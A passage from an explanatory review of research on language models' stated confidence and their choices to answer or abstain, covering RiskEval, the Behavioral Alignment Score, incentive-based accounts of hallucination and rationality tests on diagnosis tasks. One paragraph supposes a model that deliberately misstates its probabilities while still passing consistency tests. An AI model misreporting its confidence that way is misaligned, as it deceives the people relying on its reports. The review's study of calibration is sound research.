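Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test in January 2026 and called it RiskEval. They tested ten models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-4-Maverick, Gemma-3n, Qwen3-Next-Thinking, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without its thinking mode. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that these models nearly always get right. The prompt gave the points for each outcome but not the threshold.

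The researchers scored decisions in two ways. Policy consistency is the share of decisions that match the best policy for the model's stated confidence. Regret is the number of points a wrong decision loses on average, again judged by the stated confidence. Dividing regret by $1+\lambda$ gives the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold, so a model that answers with a stated confidence of 0.70 when the penalty is 10 has a normalised regret of 0.91 − 0.70 = 0.21. The researchers also divided the models' actual scores by $1+\lambda$.

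Abstention hardly moved as the penalty rose, and neither did stated confidence. These are results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 points or more:

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Policy consistency | Normalised score | Score if it had followed its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
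| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 0.76 | 0.47 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.85 | 0.73 | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

Wang and colleagues write that the models almost never abstained, but GPT-5-mini seems to be an exception. A model that answers every question has a normalised score equal to its accuracy minus the threshold, so GPT-5-mini would have needed an accuracy of at least 37% to score −0.54 without abstaining. Its confidence and calibration error suggest that only about 10% of its answers were right, so it must have abstained on roughly a third of the questions. If that share was about the same at every penalty, GPT-5-mini had some way of selecting which questions to skip that depended little on the penalty.

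The last column of the table shows the scores the models would have had if software had applied the threshold to their stated confidence. The improvement is large, but it comes mostly from answering less. On Humanity's Last Exam at these penalties, all ten models would still have scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. On GPQA, the best score under the rule was 0.007, when even a perfect set of answers could score no more than 0.09. A rule that ignored confidence, answering everything at low penalties and nothing at high ones, might have gained nearly as much. Including it would have shown how much the stated confidence itself was worth. (On GSM8K the rule slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score, because the model's stated confidence was too low and the rule withheld right answers.)

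Wang and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to use the stated confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if it was too low. This made almost no difference. They conclude that the models have a deep-seated tendency to answer, which simple prompting cannot override. But both versions of the prompt also included the instruction "provide your best answer", which a model trained to follow instructions might treat as a request to answer. Neither version gave a confidence threshold for answering, so a model could have failed either because it didn't work out the threshold or because it did but didn't apply it.

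### Whether the models knew how uncertain they were

According to Wang and colleagues, models often "know" their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam, which range from 0.47 to 0.85 across the ten models, seem inconsistent with this claim. A model that states a confidence of 0.67 but is right about 10% of the time has a poor estimate of its own uncertainty.

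A model's confidence might still indicate which of its answers are more likely to be wrong. To test this, the researchers gradually discarded each model's least confident answers and averaged the accuracy of those that remained at each step. If confidence carried no information, this average would be about the same as the model's overall accuracy. GPT-5-mini's average was 0.27, well above the accuracy of about 0.10 that its other figures suggest, so its confidence seems to have carried some information. GPT-4.1-mini's average was 0.05, no better than its overall accuracy, so its confidence was useless even for ranking its answers.

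The claim is better supported on GPQA, where GPT-5-nano was well calibrated. With penalties of 10 or more, its average stated confidence was 0.68, but its decisions matched the best policy only 0.5% of the time. It answered almost every question, although the best policy given its fairly accurate confidence was to abstain on almost all of them. GPT-5-mini was about as well calibrated and matched the best policy 16% of the time.

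Poor calibration also doesn't explain the mismatch on Humanity's Last Exam. Answering at a stated confidence of 0.67 when the threshold is 0.91 is inconsistent whether the true chance of being right is 10% or 67%. But poor calibration does undermine the idea that these models had good information and failed to use it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's decisions might follow an internal probability that differs from the one it states. To justify answering at a penalty of 100 points, that probability would have to be at least 99%. Zhang and colleagues' finding that token confidence in instruction-tuned models is often close to 1 makes this more plausible. A model acting on such a signal would be consistent but badly overconfident. Wang and colleagues did not measure token confidence, so their results can't rule this out for models that answered everything. This explanation fits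 GPT-5-mini less well, because that model seems to have skipped many questions regardless of the penalty.

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

A developer may want to know how useful a model's stated confidence is before settling on a penalty. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a single number for this, the Behavioral Alignment Score. They imagine a user who has a threshold $t$, accepts the model's answer if the stated confidence $s$ is at least $t$, and otherwise ignores it. A right answer is worth 1 to this user, a wrong one costs $t/(1-t)$, the penalty that makes $t$ the right threshold, and an ignored answer is worth 0. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

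$$U=\begin{cases}s & \text{if the answer is right}\\ s+\ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The second line is the integral of $-t/(1-t)$ from 0 to $s$, because users with thresholds above $s$ never accept the answer. A wrong answer with $s=0.70$ scores −0.50, and one with $s=0.99$ scores −3.62. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected score is $s+(1-p)\ln(1-s)$. Its derivative, $1-(1-p)/(1-s)$, is zero only at $s=p$, where the expected score is highest, so the score is strictly proper.

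Log loss, a common alternative, is also strictly proper. It is $-\ln s$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-s)$ for a wrong one, so it penalises giving 0.01 to a right answer as much as giving 0.99 to a wrong one. Under the Behavioral Alignment Score, the first mistake only forgoes a gain of up to 1 point, while the second loses 3.62. Suppose a model gives two answers, one of which is right. Its average log loss is 3.45 whether it gives both answers 0.999 or both 0.001, but its Behavioral Alignment Score is −2.45 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second. Someone who relied on the model would often act on the wrong answer in the first case and almost never act at all in the second.

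The two measures mostly agreed on the twelve models Wu and colleagues tested, because the models erred almost entirely toward overconfidence. The score differed more from ECE. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (68.1% and 68.8%) but scored −2.97 and −1.26, because Llama gave extremely high confidence to more of its wrong answers. All twelve models scored above zero on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but below zero on SimpleQA, where a user with a random threshold would have been better off ignoring them.

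Recalibrating Llama's confidence using 1,000 other questions raised its SimpleQA score to 0.02. It would have scored about the same by stating 19% confidence, equal to its accuracy, for every answer. Recalibration removed the overconfidence, but the corrected confidence gave little information about which answers were right.

The score gives every threshold equal weight, so half the weight is on penalties below 1 point and only 9% on penalties above 10. Wu and colleagues also offer versions with more weight on high thresholds, and GPT-4o's MedQA score falls from 0.70 to 0.47 under one of them. An imaginary user decides whether to accept each answer, so the score doesn't measure the model's own behaviour, despite its name. A model could therefore score well and still answer everything in RiskEval.

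### Whether grading explains the reluctance to abstain

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models guess because most tests reward guessing. These tests give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which is the case $\lambda=0$. The threshold is then zero, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A random guess among four options, for example, earns 0.25 on average. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four of the best-known benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) give no credit for abstaining. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by such scores, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

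The peer-reviewed version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives an example. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the scoring rule in the prompt. When the models were told in the prompt that errors carried no penalty and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini.

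This account explains why models guess in general, and probably part of what Wang and colleagues saw, but it doesn't by itself explain why the models ignored a stated penalty. Students who guess on ordinary tests often leave blanks once they learn that wrong answers lose marks. Explaining the RiskEval results also requires assuming that the models rarely met varying penalties in training and so never learned to use them. This is plausible, but training models to respond to different penalties has had mixed results. Vempala, who co-wrote the 2025 work, describes it as "entirely theoretical" in a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

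Stronger models also seem to respond to a scoring rule. The 2026 paper tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they still answered too often and scored less than if they had always abstained. The prompts were more helpful than Wang and colleagues' because they gave both the threshold and the score for abstaining. Differences in models, questions and prompts could all have contributed to the different result.

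### Wording and payoffs in later tests

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, varied the wording and the threshold separately on the same 500 factual questions. The main tests used twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo, Tulu and SmolLM families. Like Kalai and colleagues, Moon's prompts gave points for abstaining, which is equivalent to penalising errors. The average abstention rates were:

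| Prompt | Threshold 0.50 (penalty 1) | Threshold 0.75 (penalty 3) | Threshold 0.90 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding one line about the form of the reply to the prompt raised abstention by about 70 percentage points. Raising the penalty ninefold reduced abstention, when it should have increased it, by 5.5 points without that line and 0.8 points with it. Models declined to answer a question at one threshold and then answered it at a higher one on 13.5% of questions on average, and on up to 40% for a single model. A model that maximised its expected points and had a fixed probability of being correct would never do this. Researchers who used only the prompt with the added line, at a single high penalty, could easily mistake the high abstention rate for caution about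 the penalty.

These results make RiskEval's instruction to "provide your best answer" look more important. They also suggest that reversing the instruction would have made the models abstain more often without making them sensitive to the penalty.

To test whether the models could apply a threshold at all, Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct and asked whether to submit it. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. A model that applied the threshold loosely would have scored about 0.22. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 scored much higher, at 0.46 and 0.31. But even they barely changed how often they answered real questions when the threshold rose, so being able to use a stated probability was evidently not enough for them to apply the threshold to their own answers.

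GPT-5-mini changes its behaviour when the prompt offers points for abstaining. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, offered it 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", asked for its confidence and added some principles about honesty. With a reward $\gamma$ for abstaining, the threshold becomes

$$\frac{\lambda+\gamma}{1+\lambda}$$

which is 0.70 here. On PopQA, GPT-5-mini answered 56% of questions, down from 97% when simply asked, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. When it abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess anyway. They found that it had withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right, so it was choosing sensibly which questions to skip.

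The model still answered too often given the payoffs. At 64% accuracy, its answers earned about 0.29 points on average, less than the 0.4 for abstaining. Its overall average, including abstentions, was about 0.34 points, so it would have earned more by saying "I don't know" every time.

Zong and colleagues also found that a reward for abstaining had a much stronger effect than a penalty for errors. A model that maximised expected points would treat the two alike whenever they gave the same threshold. For example, if the penalty is 1 and there is no reward, either adding a reward of 0.4 or raising the penalty to 2.33 moves the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70. The models may be reacting to the suggestion that abstaining is good, in which case the penalty at which they start to abstain does not reveal a probability.

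### Training with penalties

Models may ignore penalties because their training didn't include them, but adding penalties to training can make models abstain too much. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this using reinforcement learning with the same scoring as RiskEval. When answering everything loses points on average, a model can quickly improve its score by abstaining more on every question. Once it almost never answers, training gives it hardly any feedback about the questions it could get right, and the usual pull towards its original behaviour fades too. Within ten training steps, the models stopped answering questions they could still solve. Their average score rose towards zero throughout, so the training curve appeared to show improvement. Training the confidence the models reported worked better and raised accuracy,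 calibration and the share of questions answered.

Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), whose work Moon reviews, trained a single model to take the penalty into account, but it responded only weakly to changes in the penalty. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better and beat an externally applied threshold when penalties were high.

Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but 17% at 0.3, a threshold not used in training, where it should have answered more. After training on four thresholds, the model did answer more at the lower threshold, with 64% answered at 0.3 and 27% at 0.5. But how often a trained model answered still depended on the exact prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, the model trained on two thresholds answered 1% of questions, but more than 90% when Moon added "Keep your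 reply to a few words".

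## A test that does not assume what the model values

A bet or an abstention implies a particular probability only if the researcher knows what the model is trying to achieve. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, get around this by asking a different question. They take the probability that a model states on request, leave open what the model values, and ask whether any roughly rational agent could believe that probability and still choose as the model did. If no such agent is possible, then no assumption about the model's values will reconcile its stated probabilities with its choices. (They did not study unprompted hedges.)

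### An agent that usually picks the better action

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Hardly any model would meet this standard, because models choose their words partly at random. Yamin and colleagues therefore test whether a model behaves like a perturbed utility maximizer, an agent that takes an action more often when that action's expected utility rises but does not always take the best one.

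Suppose a doctor can diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. Let $\theta$ be 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, let $p$ be the doctor's probability that the patient is ill, and let $u(a,\theta)$ be the value of action $a$ in each case. The agent chooses how often to take each action, so that the frequencies $\lambda_a$ maximize

$$\sum_a \lambda_a\bigl[p\,u(a,1)+(1-p)\,u(a,0)\bigr]-C(\lambda)$$

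The sum is the agent's expected utility from choosing with those frequencies. $C$ is a penalty that depends only on the frequencies and is usually high when the agent takes the same action every time. $C$ must be strictly convex so that each belief has a single best set of frequencies.

For example, suppose diagnosing is worth 2 if the patient is ill and −1 if not, ruling the illness out is worth −2 if the patient is ill and 1 if not, and deferring is worth 0 either way. If the probability of illness is 0.6, the expected utilities are 0.8 for diagnosing, −0.8 for ruling the illness out and 0 for deferring. If $C$ is $\sum_a\lambda_a\ln\lambda_a$, a common choice, the agent diagnoses 61% of the time, defers 27% of the time and rules the illness out 12% of the time. If all the values were ten times as large, it would diagnose 99.97% of the time.

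The researchers do not need to know $u$ or $C$. They only assume that both are the same for every patient.

### Choices must carry no extra information

For a perturbed utility maximizer, the evidence about a patient affects the choice only through $p$. Among patients with the same stated probability, the choice must therefore be independent of whether the patient is ill, or $a\perp\theta\mid p$. Here are two invented models that each gave 100 patients a 70% probability of being ill. In both cases, 70 were ill.

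| | Ill among the 50 it diagnosed | Ill among the 50 it deferred on |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 35 | 35 |
| Model B | 45 | 25 |

Only Model A meets the independence condition. An agent that gave all 100 patients the same probability could not pick out the ones more likely to be ill, whatever it valued. Model B never saw who was ill, so it must have used something in the evidence that its stated probability left out. For instance, a report of a heart murmur might have affected its decision more than it affected its stated probability.

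Model B fails the test even though its stated probability is perfectly calibrated, so good calibration does not guarantee independence. Independence does not require good calibration either, because Model A would still have passed if only 10 patients in each half of its group had been ill.

The condition also allows for agents that distort probabilities consistently, as people do in prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choice. An agent that treats every 70% as if it were 60% can pass. A useless agent can also pass, such as Yamin and colleagues' example of one that acts at random and states random probabilities.

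### Choices must move with the probability

The other condition concerns patients with different stated probabilities. Let $d_a=u(a,1)-u(a,0)$, which is how much more an action is worth if the patient is ill than if healthy. With the values above, $d_a$ is 3 for diagnosing, 0 for deferring and −3 for ruling out. As the stated probability of illness rises, the agent must not shift towards actions with a lower $d_a$.

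To see why, let $q$ be the agent's frequencies at probability $p$ and $q'$ its frequencies at a higher probability $p'$, and let $v(p)$ be the list of expected utilities at $p$. Each set of frequencies is the best one for its own probability, so

$$q\cdot v(p)-C(q)\ge q'\cdot v(p)-C(q')$$

$$q'\cdot v(p')-C(q')\ge q\cdot v(p')-C(q)$$

Adding the two lines cancels the costs and leaves $(q'-q)\cdot(v(p')-v(p))\ge 0$. Since the expected utilities change by $(p'-p)\,d$, this means

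$$\sum_a q_a\,d_a\;\le\;\sum_a q'_a\,d_a$$

The general form of this condition, which covers any number of possible states of the world, is called cyclic monotonicity. With only two states, ill and healthy, it reduces to the inequality above.

Two more invented models, which can only diagnose or rule out, show what this excludes:

| Stated probability | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C diagnoses | 10% | 40% | 90% |
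| Model D diagnoses | 10% | 70% | 40% |

Model C passes the test. Model D fails because it diagnosed more often at 50% than at 20%, but less often again at 80%. The increase makes sense only if diagnosing is worth more when the patient is ill, and in that case Model D should have diagnosed even more often at 80%. If diagnosing were worth more when the patient is healthy, that would explain the drop but not the increase.

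Since the researchers don't know $d$, they have a program search for values that satisfy the inequality. Because these values can be strange, a model that diagnosed less often as the probability of illness rose would pass. An agent that wanted ill people to go undiagnosed would do the same.

A model passes strictly if every change in its frequencies raises the average of $d$, and weakly if some changes leave it the same. A weak pass fits only an agent that is sometimes exactly indifferent between sets of frequencies, and it can be uninformative. If a model never rules the illness out, the program can assign values so that the patient's condition affects only the value of ruling it out. Both sides of the inequality are then zero, so any pattern of diagnosing and deferring passes weakly.

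### Why there is nothing else to test in the same data

Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model's record meets both conditions, some agent of this kind could have produced it, provided that ties are allowed. The proof constructs an agent that believes the model's stated probabilities and, at each probability, takes each action as often as the model did. Cyclic monotonicity guarantees that some utility function and cost make those frequencies optimal. The agent's choices depend only on the stated probability, and the independence condition means the model's did too, so the agent produces the same combinations of stated probability, choice and outcome, in the same proportions.

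No further test on that record could distinguish the model from the rational agent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) makes the same point about tests of AI systems in general. When a set of conditions is necessary and sufficient for a standard of rationality, checking them tests everything the standard implies about the data. Learning more requires new data, such as the model's answers to related questions.

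### Results on four diagnosis tasks

The researchers used four medical questions: whether a patient has structural heart disease, whether a patient has diabetes or prediabetes, whether a crying infant has colic, and whether a child has a fever. The heart and diabetes cases came from large sets of real records, and the others came from probability models built by a paediatric expert. The language models tested were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Newer models have since surpassed all of them.

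Each of the 16 pairings of model and task had 200 cases, each repeated five times. The model gave its probability and its decision in separate sessions, so neither answer could influence the other. Both prompts contained the same evidence, unlike Pal and colleagues' betting prompt, which added a market price. The decision prompt asked whether the model could make a decision about the patient and what it would decide if it had to. Answering "no" to the first question counted as deferring. The prompt mentioned no payoffs or penalties.

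To test independence, the researchers estimated conditional mutual information, which measures how much information a choice gives about the outcome once the stated probability is known. It is 0 if the choice adds none. Model B in the invented example scores about 0.10 nats, and the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome is about 0.69.

| | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
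| Heart disease | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colic | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Fever | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Diabetes | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

Every estimate was significantly above zero, so independence failed in all 16 pairings. To judge the size of the failure, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone and then with the model's choice added. Adding the choice improved the predictions by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5 to 6% for the other models.

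The estimates in the table may be too high. Each pairing has 1,000 rows of data but only 200 separate outcomes, because the five repetitions of a case share one outcome. The first version of the study, from February 2026, also tested how much knowing the outcome helped predict the choice. For Llama on colic, which has the highest score in the table, the improvement was only 0.6%, which could easily be chance. Three other pairings also showed no clear improvement. The independence condition probably fails for most of these pairings, but whether it fails for all 16 depends on the method.

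The models did much better on cyclic monotonicity. They passed strictly in nine pairings, passed weakly in six, and failed in one. Some of the weak passes may be trivial, because a model that almost always defers may never use one of the other actions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study with the same models and tasks, found that models almost always deferred in some settings.

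The first version compared actions two at a time. When the choice was between diagnosing and ruling out, only Llama on diabetes had significant reversals, in half of the comparisons. Most of the other reversals involved deferring, and GPT-5 with high reasoning had no reversals. So a higher stated probability usually went with more diagnoses, but it did not capture everything that affected the decision.

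In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder, the study's senior author, describes strong models as "pretty close" to satisfying such conditions. That description is fair for GPT-5 with high reasoning, at least on tasks with one unknown fact and three possible actions. Wilder adds that more complicated settings would stress the models more.

### Why recalibration does not help

The independence condition still failed in every pairing after Yamin and colleagues adjusted the stated probabilities to make them more accurate. They used isotonic regression, which replaces each stated probability with one that fits the outcomes better. This method can merge two probabilities but never reverses their order. After the adjustment, the score in the table above went up in 15 of the 16 pairings.

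Both conditions use the stated probabilities only to sort patients into groups and to put the groups in order. If a correction turned every 70% into 55% and every 80% into 60%, the groups and their order would stay the same, and so would the results. The correction cannot add information that is missing from the stated probabilities.

Merging groups can make a model fail the test when it would otherwise have passed. Suppose that 70% of the patients with a stated probability of 60% are ill, but only 60% of those with a stated probability of 70% are. If the groups are equally large, isotonic regression gives everyone 65%. A model that deferred on the first group and diagnosed the second would pass before this correction, because it made the same choice for everyone in each group. It would fail afterward, because the patients it deferred on in the merged group are more often ill than those it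 diagnosed.

Yamin and colleagues conclude from the recalibration results that the model's stated probabilities do not match the internal representations that drive its decisions. They may be right, but recalibration was very unlikely to fix the failure, whatever its cause.

Passing both conditions does not rule out deliberate misreporting either, as the researchers acknowledge. A model might always state half of its real probability and diagnose when the real one is above 80%. It would then appear to diagnose above 40%, just like an honest agent that worried more about missing an illness. So passing does not establish that a model that says 70% is acting on 70% rather than on the 91% implied by its choice in the *Fight Club* quiz.

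The same feature lets the test work without numbers. Researchers could group a model's answers by the hedge it used and order the groups from "possibly" to "certainly". But each hedge covers a wide range of probabilities, and this alone could easily make a model fail the independence condition.

### Rounded reports, noisy reports and changing values

A stated number can also be too coarse or noisy. Suppose a model believes half of its 100 patients have an 80% chance of being ill and the other half 60%, but states 70% for all of them. It diagnoses the first half and defers on the second. If its beliefs are accurate, 40 of the 50 patients it diagnosed are ill, as are 30 of the 50 it deferred on. The model fails the independence condition even though it acted on its beliefs perfectly and misstated them by only ten points.

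Rounding error alone seems too small to explain the results. If a model had accurate beliefs and rounded them to the nearest ten points, its score would be below 0.02 at every stated probability. All but one of the scores in the table are well above that.

Random error is harder to dismiss. When the researchers asked for the same probability five times, the answers had an average standard deviation of about 0.10. An error of ten points either way, as in the example, gives a score of 0.024 at a stated probability of 70% and about 0.07 at 10%. This could account for most of the heart disease and diabetes scores, though not for the scores of 0.2 to 0.4 unless the estimates are badly inflated. (All of these calculations assume that the belief behind the choice is accurate. If the belief varies less than the true risk does, the same error hides a larger difference between patients.)

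The appendix reports how much the repeated answers varied but does not correct for it, so noise could still explain the failure of the independence test. One way to check would be to average the five stated probabilities for each case and rerun the test. Averaging would cut the random error by more than half, so a failure caused by noise should become smaller.

The companion study averaged the five answers, and separately added random error to single answers, when estimating how the models weighed different mistakes. Averaging changed those estimates by less than 2%, and adding error with a standard deviation of 0.05 changed them by at most 2.5%. These small changes don't settle whether noise affects the independence test. The estimates depend on the overall relationship between probabilities and choices, which can hold despite a lot of noise, whereas the independence test is sensitive to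 whatever the stated probability has missed. The added error was also only half as large as the variation already in the answers.

The model's values might also change from patient to patient. A doctor might be more reluctant to rule out an illness in a lethargic infant than in a lively one, even when the probability of illness is the same. If lethargic infants are also ill more often, that doctor's choices will carry extra information about the outcome, so the doctor will fail the independence condition.

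In the first version of the study, Yamin and colleagues tried to allow for this by including the evidence about each patient in their predictions of the choice. Knowing the outcome then improved the predictions less, but the improvement was still significant in 12 of the 16 pairings, which they took as a sign of inconsistency that the evidence could not explain. This does not follow, because the model saw only the evidence, so its choice cannot carry any information about the outcome beyond what the evidence provides. Any remaining improvement must have come from the prediction method, for example because it did not make full use of the evidence.

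The test still assumes that the model values the same things in every case. No test of this kind can allow values to vary freely with the evidence, because such values could explain any choice. Wilder similarly says that any behaviour can be made to look rational by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences to the agent.

### Probabilities that do not add up

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the stated probabilities were consistent with one another. The law of iterated expectation requires a probability to equal the average of what it would be after learning some further fact, weighted by how likely each version of the fact is:

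$$P(\theta=1)=\sum_j P(z=j)\,P(\theta=1\mid z=j)$$

Suppose a model gives a patient a 40% chance of heart disease. It also gives a 30% chance that the patient's heart scan is abnormal, a 70% chance of heart disease if the scan is abnormal, and a 20% chance if it is normal. The last three probabilities imply that the chance of heart disease is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 35%, so the model's answers are inconsistent by 5 percentage points.

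The language models' errors were typically much larger than those of a standard statistical method trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently the best, and models whose choices fitted their stated probabilities better did not reliably make smaller errors. Coherence and action consistency are separate properties because an agent can act faithfully on each of its probabilities even if those probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

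A rational agent's probability should not depend on how somebody will score it. The researchers told the models that they would score the answers by squared error, which is a proper scoring rule. For the GPT-5 models and DeepSeek-R1, this changed the stated probabilities by about as much as asking again did. Llama's changed by a root mean square of 0.22, more than twice its usual variation. Llama's stated probabilities are therefore a doubtful measure of any stable belief, which fits its poor results on independence. Yamin and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Ronayne, Veneziani and Zame in which more than half of the human participants failed a similar test.

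### Working out what the model values

If the stated probability is close enough to the belief behind the choices, researchers can also estimate the model's values. The companion study represents these values as three penalties, for a false diagnosis, a missed illness and a deferral. Only the ratios between the penalties matter. If they are 1, 4 and 0.5 respectively, a rational agent should rule the illness out when its probability is below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50% and defer in between. The researchers find the penalties that best fit a model's choices, then count how often the model's choice is the best one given those penalties and the stated probability.

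| Model | With the costs the model recommends | With costs fitted to its choices | With its stated probability in the prompt, costs refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

Yamin and colleagues take the low figures in the first column as evidence that models cannot describe the costs they act on, but the prompt asked what the costs should be. A model could recommend one set of costs and act on another without misdescribing itself. The figures in the second column are higher partly because the researchers chose the costs to fit the choices. For example, a model that always deferred would score 100% if the researchers set the cost of deferral low enough.

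For the last column, the researchers copied the probability the model had stated in one session into the decision prompt of another. GPT-5 with high reasoning then made the best choice every time, compared with about three quarters of the time when it could not see the number, so it can evidently act on a probability it is shown. One would expect this result if the stated number were a noisy report of the belief behind its earlier choices, because the model and the researchers would now be using the same figure. But the prompt presented the number as an estimate without saying that it was the model's own, so the model may just have adopted it. Seeing the number also made the models more willing to decide, as if the penalty for deferring the decision had increased, so it changed more than the probability they were acting on.

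## Whether a model whose words and choices diverge has partial beliefs

The model in the *Fight Club* quiz says "probably" but submits an answer that is worth submitting only if it is at least 91% likely to be right. The model could be 95% sure but bad at putting that into words, which is a separate skill that people with steady beliefs often lack. Or it could be 70% sure, which "probably" describes accurately, and have submitted the answer anyway because it never worked out the threshold or because its training had made it reluctant to leave a question unanswered.

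Both explanations assume that a single belief underlies the words and the choice. But a model computes each reply separately, so it might be 70% sure in conversation and 95% sure after reading the rules of a quiz, and there might be no fact about how sure it is overall. It might also have no degree of belief at all. Its training text shows how people talk about film directors and how contestants behave in quizzes, and a model could learn to imitate both without anything linking the two.

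Experiments can help to decide between these explanations, but the answer also depends on what a partial belief is.

### Beliefs inferred from behaviour

If de Finetti was right to equate belief with betting price, a model whose words and choices diverge does have partial beliefs, and its choices determine them. On this view, a model that acts to gain points and submits its answer is at least 91% confident in that answer, whatever it said beforehand.

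One well-known objection is the case of a monk who thinks some things are more likely than others but has no preferences, so he would never choose one bet over another. Some bets are also worthless even to the winner. Nobody would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if humanity is extinct by 2100, yet people have opinions about how likely extinction is.

Ramsey's broader approach infers beliefs and values together from an agent's preferences. It doesn't help with the monk, and the same choices can fit several combinations of belief and value. For example, suppose the quiz model values a point won twice as much if Fincher directed the film. Submitting "Fincher" is then worthwhile when $2p>10(1-p)$, so the probability required falls from 91% to 83%. Some philosophers conclude that partial belief is a basic concept that theories of rational choice should start from rather than try to define.

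Interpretivists also tie belief to behaviour, but more loosely. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* uses a version from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman, in which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Speaking is an action, so hedges are evidence along with bets. Dispositionalists, whose view *AI Wellbeing* (2025) also applies to AI agents, hold that believing something means being disposed to act in suitable ways across many situations, and some versions add dispositions to think or feel. A model that bets as if it were sure but hedges when it speaks has only some of these dispositions, so a dispositionalist could say that it partly fits the description of a confident believer.

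*Beliefs and Behavior* tested the interpretivist idea on nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. It used about 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher. The models answered 16 separate questions about each case. One asked for a probability, two asked for a rating in five steps, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to take a bet. The paper then inferred one hidden number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. It did not study unprompted hedges.

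For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable. A version with two hidden numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance.

An interpretivist can credit a model with a belief even though its words and bets disagree, provided that they disagree in a regular way. If a model reliably says 60% about things it will bet on at a price of 0.80, an observer who knows this pattern can easily predict its bets. Weaker models in the study often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision when the researchers described it in terms of costs.

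The researchers accept that a sceptic can explain the predictions too. All 16 answers concerned the same patient. A sign of kidney damage might raise the stated probability through one learned habit and the chance of ordering a test through another. The answers would then rise and fall together even if no belief connected them.

### Beliefs as inner states

Mentalists hold that credences are inner states that cause both speech and choice. On this view, an observer could predict a model's behavior perfectly by attributing to it a belief it doesn't have. Keeling and Street ask whether researchers who attribute confidence to language models mean it literally, whether such states exist, and whether current methods detect them.

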